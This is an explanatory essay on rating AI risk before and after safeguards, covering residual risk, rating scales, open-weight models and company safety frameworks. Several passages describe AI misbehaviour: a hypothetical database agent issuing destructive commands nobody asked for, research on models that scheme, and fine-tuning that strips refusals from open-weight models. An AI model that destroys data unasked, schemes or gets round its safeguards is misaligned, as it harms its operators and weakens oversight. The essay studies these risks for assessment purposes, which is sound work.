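# Rating AI risk after safeguards: residual risk, rating scales and conservative defaults

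## Risk before and after controls: the basic terms

A risk assessment of an AI system estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Theoretical risk, which risk managers usually call inherent risk, is the risk the system would pose with no safeguards, such as filters, human approval or ways to undo damage. Residual risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards work as well as they actually do. A system can have a very large theoretical risk and a small residual one, so a rating of "low" means little until the reader knows which of the two it describes. People disagree over which one a rating should describe.

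Both ideas are older than AI and come from product safety, information security and corporate risk management. Standards bodies in those fields have written definitions that overlap but don't quite match. Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, wrote a lexicon for its staff because several meanings of risk, hazard and harm were in use.

### Hazard, harm and risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, is a guide from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC for committees that write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm.

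Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, look after its databases. The agent has permission to delete records, and it occasionally issues a command that would destroy data nobody meant to delete. The agent's tendency to do this is the hazard, each such command is a hazardous event, and the lost data is the harm. It is debatable whether lost data is damage to "property" in the Guide 51 sense, but the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies in 2012, counts the destruction or loss of information as harm, whether to the organisation itself, an individual, another organisation or the country.

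ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The NIST handbook similarly describes risk as typically a function of the adverse impact of an event and the likelihood that the event occurs.

The exception is the general management standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and allows that effect to be positive. A late product launch is then a risk, and so is an unexpectedly good quarter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares the two traditions and gives Guide 51 priority for the most capable AI systems, arguing that the main objective there is to protect life and physical integrity. Guide 51's narrower meaning is also the one that fits a phrase like "the risk this model poses", since the people at risk are mostly outside the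 company and do not share its objectives.

Likelihood is the chance of something happening. ISO uses the word for both measured and judged chances, whether expressed in numbers or in words. A likelihood needs a stated period, such as the next six months or the next year, because "unlikely" means something very different over a week than over a decade. NIST asks assessors to specify the period. *Risk Management* (2022), a Bureau of Indian Standards edition identical to ISO's current vocabulary of risk terms, defines a probability as a number from 0 to 1 and a frequency as a count of events per unit of time. Ten events a year is a frequency. An assessor can turn it into a probability only by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least one event will happen this year.

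Severity is how bad the harm is when it comes. NIST's word for it is impact, and ISO's nearest word is consequence.

How to combine likelihood with severity is left open. ISO/IEC write only "combination", and the NIST risk model specifies no algorithm. The simplest rule is to multiply:

expected loss per year = harmful events per year × loss per event

This gives the average yearly loss over many years. It treats one loss of $1 million as equal to twenty losses of $50,000, though the people who bear the losses may not see them that way.

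### The database agent, with and without controls

A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe; "safeguard" and "mitigation" mean the same thing. ISO defines a control slightly more loosely, as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and cautions that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

Say the agent handles 10,000 database tasks a year and issues a destructive command in 1 of every 1,000, or 10 a year. The company has two controls. A human reviewer must approve any command that deletes data before it runs, and reviewers stop 90% of the destructive ones, so one a year gets through. The company also keeps backups, which restore the data in 95% of those cases. That leaves 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 unrecovered losses a year, or one every twenty years on average. If each unrecovered loss costs $1 million, the theoretical expected loss is $10 million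 a year and the residual expected loss is $50,000 a year.

| Controls in operation | Destructive commands that run, per year | Unrecovered losses per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | $10 million |
| Approval step only | 1 | 1 | $1 million |
| Backups only | 10 | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| Both | 1 | 0.05 | $50,000 |

The backups-only row assumes that backups would work equally well on the commands that reviewers now catch, but controls are not always independent. The arithmetic also leaves out the cost of the controls and counts a successful restoration as no loss, though in practice it takes someone an afternoon.

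The approval step lowers likelihood because fewer destructive commands run. The backups lower severity, since a command that would have cost $1 million now costs $50,000 on average, but they don't prevent commands from running.

The $50,000 is an average. In 19 of 20 incidents the data is recovered and the loss is close to nothing, and in the other the loss is the full $1 million. An assessor could therefore treat the unrecovered loss as the event. The backups would then reduce likelihood, from once a year to once in twenty years, and severity would stay at $1 million. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is closer to this approach. It counts three things towards the probability of harm: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the example these are the 10,000 tasks, the 1 in 1,000, and both controls together. The expected loss is $50,000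 a year either way. But "once a year, $50,000" and "once in twenty years, $1 million" look like different risks to anyone who grades likelihood and severity separately, so an assessor has to say which event the likelihood refers to. Here it refers to destructive commands that run, and the backups are counted as reducing severity.

If losses average 0.05 a year and occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 5% in any given year and about 39% over ten years. A company that runs the agent for a decade therefore has a fair chance of losing a million dollars' worth of data even if both controls work as described.

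### Where "before" begins

Inherent risk describes a situation that may never have existed, so assessors have to decide which protections to leave out when they estimate it. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) leaves out a wide range of them. It quotes an accounting-derived definition from the corporate risk framework COSO, in which inherent risk is the risk in the absence of any direct or focused action by management to alter it. *Inherent risk assessment*, published by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency for government bodies that plan to use AI, leaves out far fewer protections. It defines inherent risk as the level under standard operating conditions, with existing baseline controls in place, and residual risk as what remains after new or additional controls.

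The database agent's inherent risk depends on the definition used. If human approval of deletions is the company's standard practice and the backups are the new measure, the inherent risk is $1 million a year under the Australian definition and $10 million under the COSO definition. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, but a reader who compares them without checking the baseline will be off by a factor of ten.

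The baseline is even harder to set for AI systems, because some of the protection is inside the system. The agent's error rate of 1 in 1,000 is presumably due partly to training that taught the model to avoid destructive commands. An assessor could treat that training as a control and ask how often the model would err without it, or could assess the model as trained, as the example does.

A similar question comes up when designers change the system itself instead of adding a barrier around it, as when the company removes the agent's permission to delete anything. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls this inherently safe design and ranks it above guards and protective devices, which rank above warnings and instructions to users. The reason given is that protection built into a product is likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may ignore instructions.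 The guide counts such a design change as another measure for reducing risk. But an assessor who first sees the agent after the redesign will see a smaller hazard, and hence a smaller theoretical risk.

### What "after" includes

ISO/IEC define residual risk as the risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented. The word "implemented" matters because organisations often haven't carried out all the measures they planned. COSO's definitions, as NIST quote them, separate target residual risk from actual residual risk. Target residual risk is the amount an organisation would prefer to carry, given the measures it has taken or intends to take. Actual residual risk is the amount that remains after it has acted, and should be no higher than the target. If the database company had planned on backups that restore 99% of losses, its target was $10,000 a year. With backups that restore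 95%, its actual residual risk is $50,000 a year.

Residual risk can also include unidentified risk, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. For example, the agent might copy customer records to somewhere they should not be, and neither backups nor reviewers looking for deletions would help. That possibility is part of the agent's residual risk but not of the $50,000 estimate, which covers only one hazard.

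To decide whether $50,000 a year is good enough, an organisation needs an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for how much residual risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context on the basis of society's current values, and they treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. They expect the level to reflect what is achievable and at what cost, and to be reviewed as technology and knowledge improve. Within an organisation, senior leaders usually set the limit. Under the procedure in NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), they state broadly how much risk they will accept in pursuit of their aims, and managers below them turn that into specific tolerances.

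Whether a system passes can depend on the form of the criterion. The database agent passes if the limit is $100,000 in expected losses a year, but fails if the limit is one unrecovered loss every fifty years, because it produces one every twenty years. An organisation that picks the criterion after seeing the estimate can nearly always find one that the system meets.

The word "safe" also depends on such a criterion. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries residual risk. They advise writers of standards to avoid the adjective where it adds nothing, because readers may take it as a promise of no risk at all. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, relies on the same idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to British nuclear regulation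 in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. According to the paper, the work that supports such an argument in ordinary safety engineering includes identifying hazards, controlling them and setting an acceptable level of risk.

### Accepted and transferred risk

Residual risk is easy to confuse with accepted risk. The ISO vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, defines risk acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk. An organisation can make that decision without treating the risk at all, so the database company could accept the full $10 million a year and install nothing. It could also carry the residual $50,000 for years without anyone having decided to. US federal practice tries to prevent this by making a specific person responsible for the decision. The NIST handbook describes a senior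 official who authorises a system to operate and in doing so explicitly accepts the risk. The authorisation establishes who is accountable, but the expected number of losses stays at 0.05 a year. A course from FedVTE, a US government training provider, also teaches that accepting a risk typically does not reduce it. Residual risk can also include unidentified risks, and nobody can make an informed decision about those.

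Transferred risk is risk whose cost someone else, most often an insurer, has agreed to bear. If the company buys a policy that pays $900,000 towards each unrecovered loss, its own expected loss falls from $50,000 to $5,000 a year, not counting the premium. But the company still loses data just as often, and customers who needed that data are no better off.

Guide 51 and the ISO vocabulary define residual risk differently, and the difference affects ratings. In Guide 51, it is the risk that remains after measures that eliminate hazards or reduce risks. In the ISO vocabulary, it is the risk that remains after "risk treatment", which also includes insurance and an informed decision to keep the risk. Under this wider definition, a company could report $5,000 as its residual risk and be correct about its own finances. Ziosi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the term "mitigation", which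 they limit to measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm. They exclude risk transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm in itself. For AI systems that could injure people who have no contract with the developer, the narrower definition is the useful one. Under that definition, the agent's residual risk is $50,000 with or without an insurance policy.

The example supplies every number, so it hides three problems that real assessments face. First, most assessments report levels, such as "unlikely" or "moderate", and somebody has to define those levels before an assessor can say where one loss in twenty years belongs. Second, somebody has to find out whether the reviewers do stop 90% of destructive commands and the backups do restore 95%. If the reviewers stop only 80%, the residual risk doubles. Third, when nobody has measured either figure, the assessor must still assume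 something, and the estimate ranges from $50,000 a year if both controls get full credit to $10 million if they get none.

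## The argument for rating what remains, and its limits

The database agent has a theoretical risk of $10 million a year and a residual risk of $50,000. An assessor with room for only one rating has to choose between them. The argument for choosing the residual figure has three premises:

1. A rating serves a decision about a particular system in a particular use.
2. The harm to expect from that system in that use depends on its controls.
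3. Assessors can estimate the effect of the controls well enough.

If all three hold, the rating should describe the risk after controls, because that is the risk people will bear if the decision goes ahead.

Safety cases already follow the first premise, since each one covers a system in a given context, as Feakins and colleagues note. The newsletter Role Model, written by an AI safety practitioner, gives a smaller example: launching a model to ten trusted testers needs different treatment from launching the same model to a thousand business customers.

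Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests measure what a model can do, which isn't by itself a measure of risk. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. A rating based on capability alone would therefore put the two models close together. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks that SaferAI set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test on it.

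The premise about estimation also has some support. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. A new training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An assessor can use this result, although it concerns the model's behaviour and not yet harm.

Two practical reasons also favour the residual figure. The first is that theoretical ratings bunch at the top of the scale. Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for putting numbers on security risk, illustrates this in the FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk* with a bank's staff cafeteria, which the bank may consider inherently less risky than its treasury. With no controls at all, the cafeteria would have no hygiene rules, no safe food storage and no checks on who gets hired to cook, and people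 could die. Jones has struggled to find any business process that would not count as high risk without controls. Highly capable AI models would bunch in the same way, since nearly all of them could help with something terrible if they had no safeguards.

The other reason is that a theoretical rating stays the same when a company improves its safeguards. Better backups would lower the database company's residual risk but leave its theoretical risk at $10 million. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, discuss a scheme that sorts AI systems into tiers by expected harm and lets companies choose the mitigations that bring a system into a lower tier. They expect it to encourage cheaper and more effective mitigations, because either would make systems easier to deploy.

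### Deciding which controls to build

A residual rating describes the risk that remains with the chosen controls in place, so it doesn't help an organisation choose them. To choose controls, the organisation needs to know how much harm could occur without them.

The *AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS)*, a tool in the OECD's online catalogue, is meant for this earlier step. It sorts tasks that people do with generative AI into low, medium and high risk bands, based on how much the task depends on the AI being right, how easily someone can check the answer, and how much an error would matter. One high-risk feature is enough to put a task in the high band. The band indicates how much risk the organisation may have to manage, through safeguards, oversight, a redesign of the task or a decision to leave AI out. It does not determine whether AI should be used for the task.

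For the most capable models, Caputo and colleagues want developers to forecast a model's abilities from the planned computing power, data and design, and to assign it a preliminary tier before training starts. Security against theft has to be in place from the first day of training, and developers can prepare other controls for later. When developers assign this tier, they have no finished safeguards to test, so any residual rating would be a forecast of how well unbuilt controls will work.

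The theoretical figure is also useful after the controls are running. A manager who sees only "$50,000 a year" may conclude that the agent is harmless and the backups are a waste of money, when the expected loss without the backups is $1 million.

The premise that a rating serves a decision can stand, but one system involves several decisions. The argument for residual ratings works for deciding whether to accept the risk and go ahead. Other decisions, such as how hard to test the system, what to build around it and how well to guard it, require a different rating.

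### One model in three settings

Suppose a model can write working code for breaking into other people's computers. Its developer has trained it to refuse requests for such code, and the refusals stop 90% of attempts. The developer can also run a filter, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks 95% of the attempts that get past the refusals. All the figures here are invented.

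The developer might offer the model to the public as a hosted service with the filter on, or let only its own staff use it, with the filter off. Or it might publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. In that case, suppose half of the attempts use copies from which somebody has removed the refusals.

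| Setting | Attempts per year | Controls that still work | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered public service | 2,000 | Refusals and filter | 10 |
| Inside the company, no filter | 10 | Refusals | 1 |
| Open weights | 2,000 | Refusals, in half of attempts | 1,100 |

Without refusals or a filter, every attempt would succeed, so the theoretical figure in each setting equals the number of attempts, which is 2,000 a year in public and 10 a year inside the company. Even the theoretical risk therefore depends on the setting, because likelihood depends partly on how many people can reach the model.

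The hosted service has other protections that the table leaves out. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, repair the filter when someone finds a way round it, and withdraw the model. It can also restrict who can use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the training company DeepLearning.AI.

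Hosting doesn't guarantee that the controls stay in place, though. Some services let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, noted that Google at the time let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. A customer who removed them would have had something close to the open-weight model without anyone publishing the weights.

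The figure is low inside the company because few people have access, even though the controls are weaker than those on the public service. The example also counts only people who misuse the model. An internal agent with access to the company's code and accounts can do damage nobody asked for, as the database agent does, and a filter for malicious requests would help little even if it were running. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

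Theft can also move a model to a new setting. If an intruder copies the weights, the estimate of one successful attempt a year no longer applies to the stolen copy. Bowen and colleagues are particularly concerned about companies that keep research versions without refusals, because a thief who took one would have no safeguards to remove.

### When the weights are public

Open weights are the hardest case for the premise that harm depends on the controls, because many controls stop working as soon as the weights are released. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the developer gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control access and withdraw the model. The developer can't regain these abilities later, because nobody can recall the copies.

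The main safeguard that remains is the model's safety training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that residual risk then depends largely on whether this training survives when someone trains the model further. At present it often doesn't. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it by accident. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a short training run.

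The risk from removable safeguards depends on who can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to do so, and treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Tse and colleagues point out that the two groups are connected, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. This is why, in the example, half of the attempts face no refusals even though far fewer than half of the people could have removed the refusals themselves.

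Testing the model's refusals before release does not solve the problem. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse.) But CAISI added that people who run the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust.

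Residual risk still has meaning for open-weight models, because the harm still depends on the controls that last. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts fairly well, because later users cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. They can supply the missing information themselves, for example by connecting the model to a search tool, so even this control deserves only partial credit. Tse and colleagues would therefore assess a hosted model as the provider runs it, but an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. A model qualifies for full release under their framework only if the residual risk is acceptable for the modified copies as well as the original.

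OpenAI tried an assessment of this kind in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model. Earlier assessments by other developers had reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would modify that version. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold.

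The team also estimated marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose, and found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models. The team had not fine-tuned the competing models in the same way, so it underestimated their worst-case abilities and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

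As of August 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported such tests before release, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

A single model can also move between two settings within weeks. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model afterwards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A residual rating for the partner stage would have been out of date as soon as the weights were public. Tse and colleagues present this staged release as good practice, but Z.ai co-wrote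 their framework and so was praising its own decision.

Open release has benefits for safety too. Axios also reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on leading American models blocked them from helping. A control that stops attackers can also stop defenders, and a residual rating that counts only the harm from misuse leaves out that effect.

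### What "without controls" means for a trained model

Refusal training counts as a control in the table above. An assessor could instead count it as part of the model, as with the database agent's training, and the filter would then be the only control.

For the public service, that choice lowers the theoretical figure from 2,000 successful attempts a year to 200 and leaves the residual figure at 10. For open weights, the result makes no sense, because the risk "after controls" comes out more than five times as high as the risk "without" them. The theoretical figure is again 200, which assumes that the model always keeps its refusals, but people remove them and 1,100 attempts succeed.

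Testing the model as it was before it learned to refuse may not avoid the problem. Bowen and colleagues explain that no such version may exist, because developers may train a model to refuse and to do other things at the same time. Later training can also create the dangerous ability. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so an early version would presumably have been less dangerous than the current one.

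Their solution is to build a "helpful-only" model for testing, one that refuses no requests. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss and brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without damaging the model's general abilities. They then went further by adding training in biology and cybersecurity. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the level of human experts. On other biology tests, the fine-tuned version still scored below them. "Without controls" could therefore describe a model that still refuses but has no filter, a model that no longer refuses, or a model that someone has deliberately made as dangerous as possible.

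Companies have not always made clear which version of a model they tested. Meta reported running some cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues noticed that the models still refused requests. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions without defining how often they refused. These examples involve models from 2024 or earlier, but the terms are just as ambiguous for newer models.

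Jones had found the same ambiguity outside AI. He likes to ask people who rate inherent risk to describe the situation with no controls, and their descriptions always include many. He proposes instead starting from the residual risk, identifying the most important controls, and recalculating as if those had failed, one at a time or in groups. For the public service in the example, the residual figure is 10. Without the filter it is 200. Without the refusals it is 100, assuming the filter works equally well on the extra attempts, and without either it is 2,000. This method gives the assessor several figures, each with a clear meaning, and shows that the filter reduces the risk more than the refusals do.

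Even the FAIR Institute uses more than one baseline. Its *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* attributes to Jones a definition like the Australian government's, which includes existing controls in the inherent risk. By that definition, the inherent figure for the public service is 10. Any rating of theoretical risk should therefore list the controls it leaves out, which matters more than what the rating is called. For open weights, the list has to include refusal training.

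### How well anyone can estimate the effect

A residual estimate needs everything a theoretical estimate needs, plus a figure for the controls:

residual risk = theoretical risk × (1 − share of harm the controls prevent)

When controls are very good, a small error in estimating the share of loss they prevent has a large effect on the residual risk. The database agent's approval step and backups are together estimated to prevent 99.5% of the expected loss, which leaves a residual risk of $50,000 a year. If the true share is 99%, the residual risk is $100,000. If it is 95%, the residual risk is $500,000, so an error of less than five percentage points about the controls makes the risk estimate ten times too low.

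There are good reasons to expect such errors. Safeguard tests can include only the attacks that testers think of, so Bowen and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, notes that a guardrail trained on past jailbreaks may fail to recognise a new one. It also warns of risks that arise when capabilities interact, which an assessor could easily miss by reviewing each capability separately. Ziosi and colleagues note that many controls for the most advanced AI systems lack a long record of use by which to judge them.

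Assessors may also prefer one answer to another. With a limit of $100,000 a year, the database agent passes if its controls prevent 99% of the loss and fails if they prevent 98.9%. Telling those two figures apart would take a great deal of testing, so an assessor who wants the agent to pass can choose 99% without saying anything plainly false. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most advanced systems, which also pose the most risk. Using outside assessors does not always solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and may have been able to veto publication of bad results. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers call the outcome "paper safety", meaning a document that exists to confirm a decision already made.

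A theoretical rating leaves less room for this, but a developer can still test a model's abilities half-heartedly and report finding nothing dangerous. That error would carry over into the residual estimate.

The objection is serious, but it does not show that assessors should ignore controls. Leaving controls out of the estimate assumes that they prevent nothing, and for the database agent that assumption is wrong by a factor of 200. It makes more sense to give controls more credit when the evidence for them is stronger. Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety buffer between the estimate and the limit, making it larger where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is greater. The premise that assessors can estimate the effect of controls "well enough" therefore holds for only some controls.

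### Recording both ratings

One reply to all of these objections is to record the theoretical and residual ratings side by side. The theoretical rating would determine the amount of scrutiny, such as how much testing the controls get and how independent the testers must be. The residual rating would determine whether the risk is acceptable. For the database agent, the theoretical figure of $10 million would justify the expense of regularly checking that the backups can be restored, and the company would use the residual figure of $50,000 to decide whether to run the agent.

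Bowen and colleagues make a closely related proposal. They want companies to report tests from before and after mitigation, and they work out what follows from each combination of results:

| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found** | Probably safe as a hosted service or with open weights | Possibly safe to release now, but the developer needs better refusals before it builds a more capable model |
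| **Dangerous abilities found** | Possibly safe as a restricted hosted service; the developer must protect the weights | Not ready for any deployment |

Neither test alone can distinguish all four cases. A model that reliably refuses might be harmless even without its safeguards, or it might be dangerous if someone stole it.

One trial of the idea covered four then-current models, using a chemistry test and 39 dangerous questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored similarly on the test, at 70–75%, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with about half. If a score of 60% is unacceptably high, o1 might still be suitable for a hosted service, but GPT-4o is not. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, both might be suitable. The trial was meant as an illustration, not a safety assessment, since the test is only a rough stand-in for dangerous ability. It does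 show that the conclusion depends heavily on the score someone chooses as the limit.

Some people think developers can stop testing once they show either that a model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to, since either finding would complete a safety case. Bowen and colleagues answer that tests should also help developers prepare for the next model and for the failure of their safeguards. Feakins and colleagues reject the view more firmly, calling it a misreading of what a safety case is, because safety engineers keep evaluating a system until it goes out of service.

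Recording both ratings deals with the problem of choosing controls, and it keeps the theoretical risk on record in case the controls disappear. It does not make the residual estimate more accurate, although extra scrutiny may help. Another drawback is that, to measure the theoretical risk properly, a developer may have to create a version of the model that refuses nothing and then keep anyone from stealing it.

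The reply also does not set a limit on acceptable residual risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published policies, found that without defined tolerances it can be unclear how much residual risk a company considers acceptable. Two carefully recorded ratings do not help much if there is no limit to compare them with.

Two systems with the same residual risk can differ in how much harm they would do if their controls failed. A second agent with no controls might also have an expected loss of $50,000 a year, because it handles nothing valuable. It would get the same residual rating as the database agent. But if both of the database agent's controls failed for a year, the company would expect to lose $10 million, while the second agent has no controls to fail. If the estimates are right, they already include the chance of failure, and the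 two agents are equal on average. People who doubt the estimates, or who care especially about the worst case, will want a limit on the theoretical risk too. Caputo and colleagues lean this way for extremely capable AI. They argue that as long as attackers can remove or circumvent the mitigations, some systems may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever mitigations the developer applies, even if their residual rating is low.

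## Where company frameworks and laws place the rating

The developers of the most capable AI models publish frameworks, which are policies on the dangers they test for and what they will do if a test finds one. Most frameworks use a theoretical rating, then a residual one. The developer first measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, to decide whether it needs stronger ones. The developer then judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and decides whether to go ahead.

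Developers define dangerous capabilities in some detail, but for the risk that remains after safeguards, most offer only a word such as "acceptable" and leave their own executives to apply it.

### OpenAI's move from scores to judgement

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to score each model both before and after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The pre-mitigation score would come from testing versions with no safeguards, including some fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and the post-mitigation score from running the same tests on the version with safeguards.

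OpenAI tied the scores before and after mitigation to different decisions. If a model scored high or critical before mitigation, the company had to strengthen its security against theft. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or below after mitigation, and could continue developing it only if the score was high or below. OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored high in persuasion before mitigation and medium afterwards, provided the stronger security was in place.

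Anyone who knew the scores could check whether OpenAI had followed this rule. But the post-mitigation score rested on weak evidence. A model can score low by refusing to answer, as the released version of gpt-oss did in biology. Such a test also doesn't measure controls outside the model. For example, OpenAI suggested restricting a model to trusted customers as one possible mitigation, but that wouldn't change the model's answers to the test questions.

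In April 2025 OpenAI called this approach flawed and replaced it. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was still applying in September 2026, has two capability levels, High and Critical, but no score for the risk that remains after mitigation. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in its work in practice, although medium had been the official limit for release.

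OpenAI staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available tools, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group also needs a report on the safeguards if it finds that the model has reached High. That report lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that they work, and an assessment of the residual risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

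The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can ask for more evidence or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a more limited deployment. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without them, though the board can reverse the decision.

The new procedure uses better evidence, because reviewers can now consider things that no test of the model would reveal, such as how quickly staff ban abusive accounts or how hard it is for a banned user to come back. OpenAI also sets a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it no longer sets a limit on the overall result. In 2023 it defined "medium" risk for each category, but it has not defined how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimised.

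*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that spring, calls the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and so commit OpenAI to little.

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release. In 2025 it had not yet worked out what safeguards would be sufficient, and it committed to halting development until it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

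By then OpenAI had decided that the framework was too narrow. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised a revision that would cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), use by employees, and release to customers. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. The company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during research and more on the model's own good behaviour after release.

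### Tiers written for regulators

OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The new framework has three "risk tiers" for each of cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control, which means people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model.

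These tiers describe what a model can do. In biology, Tier 2 matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 matches Critical. A Tier 3 model keeps its tier even behind excellent safeguards, so anyone who reads "risk tier" as a rating of the remaining danger will overestimate the danger from that model. They could also underestimate the danger from a Tier 2 model with poor safeguards, which may be more dangerous to the public than a well-guarded Tier 3 model.

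The framework's main addition is a separate step for accepting risk. After assigning the tiers, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm, checks whether the safeguards are proportionate, and allows a safety margin. If the residual risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further mitigation. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why and lists foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning, such as further training that makes the model more capable or a new product that gives it more access.

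But the framework doesn't define "acceptable", and the older one doesn't define "sufficiently". The framework also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release addresses that risk better than testing beforehand, so it has controls to assess but no theoretical rating to compare them with.

### Anthropic's leftover risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) also uses capability thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Others concern novel weapons of that kind, the automation of research, and AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

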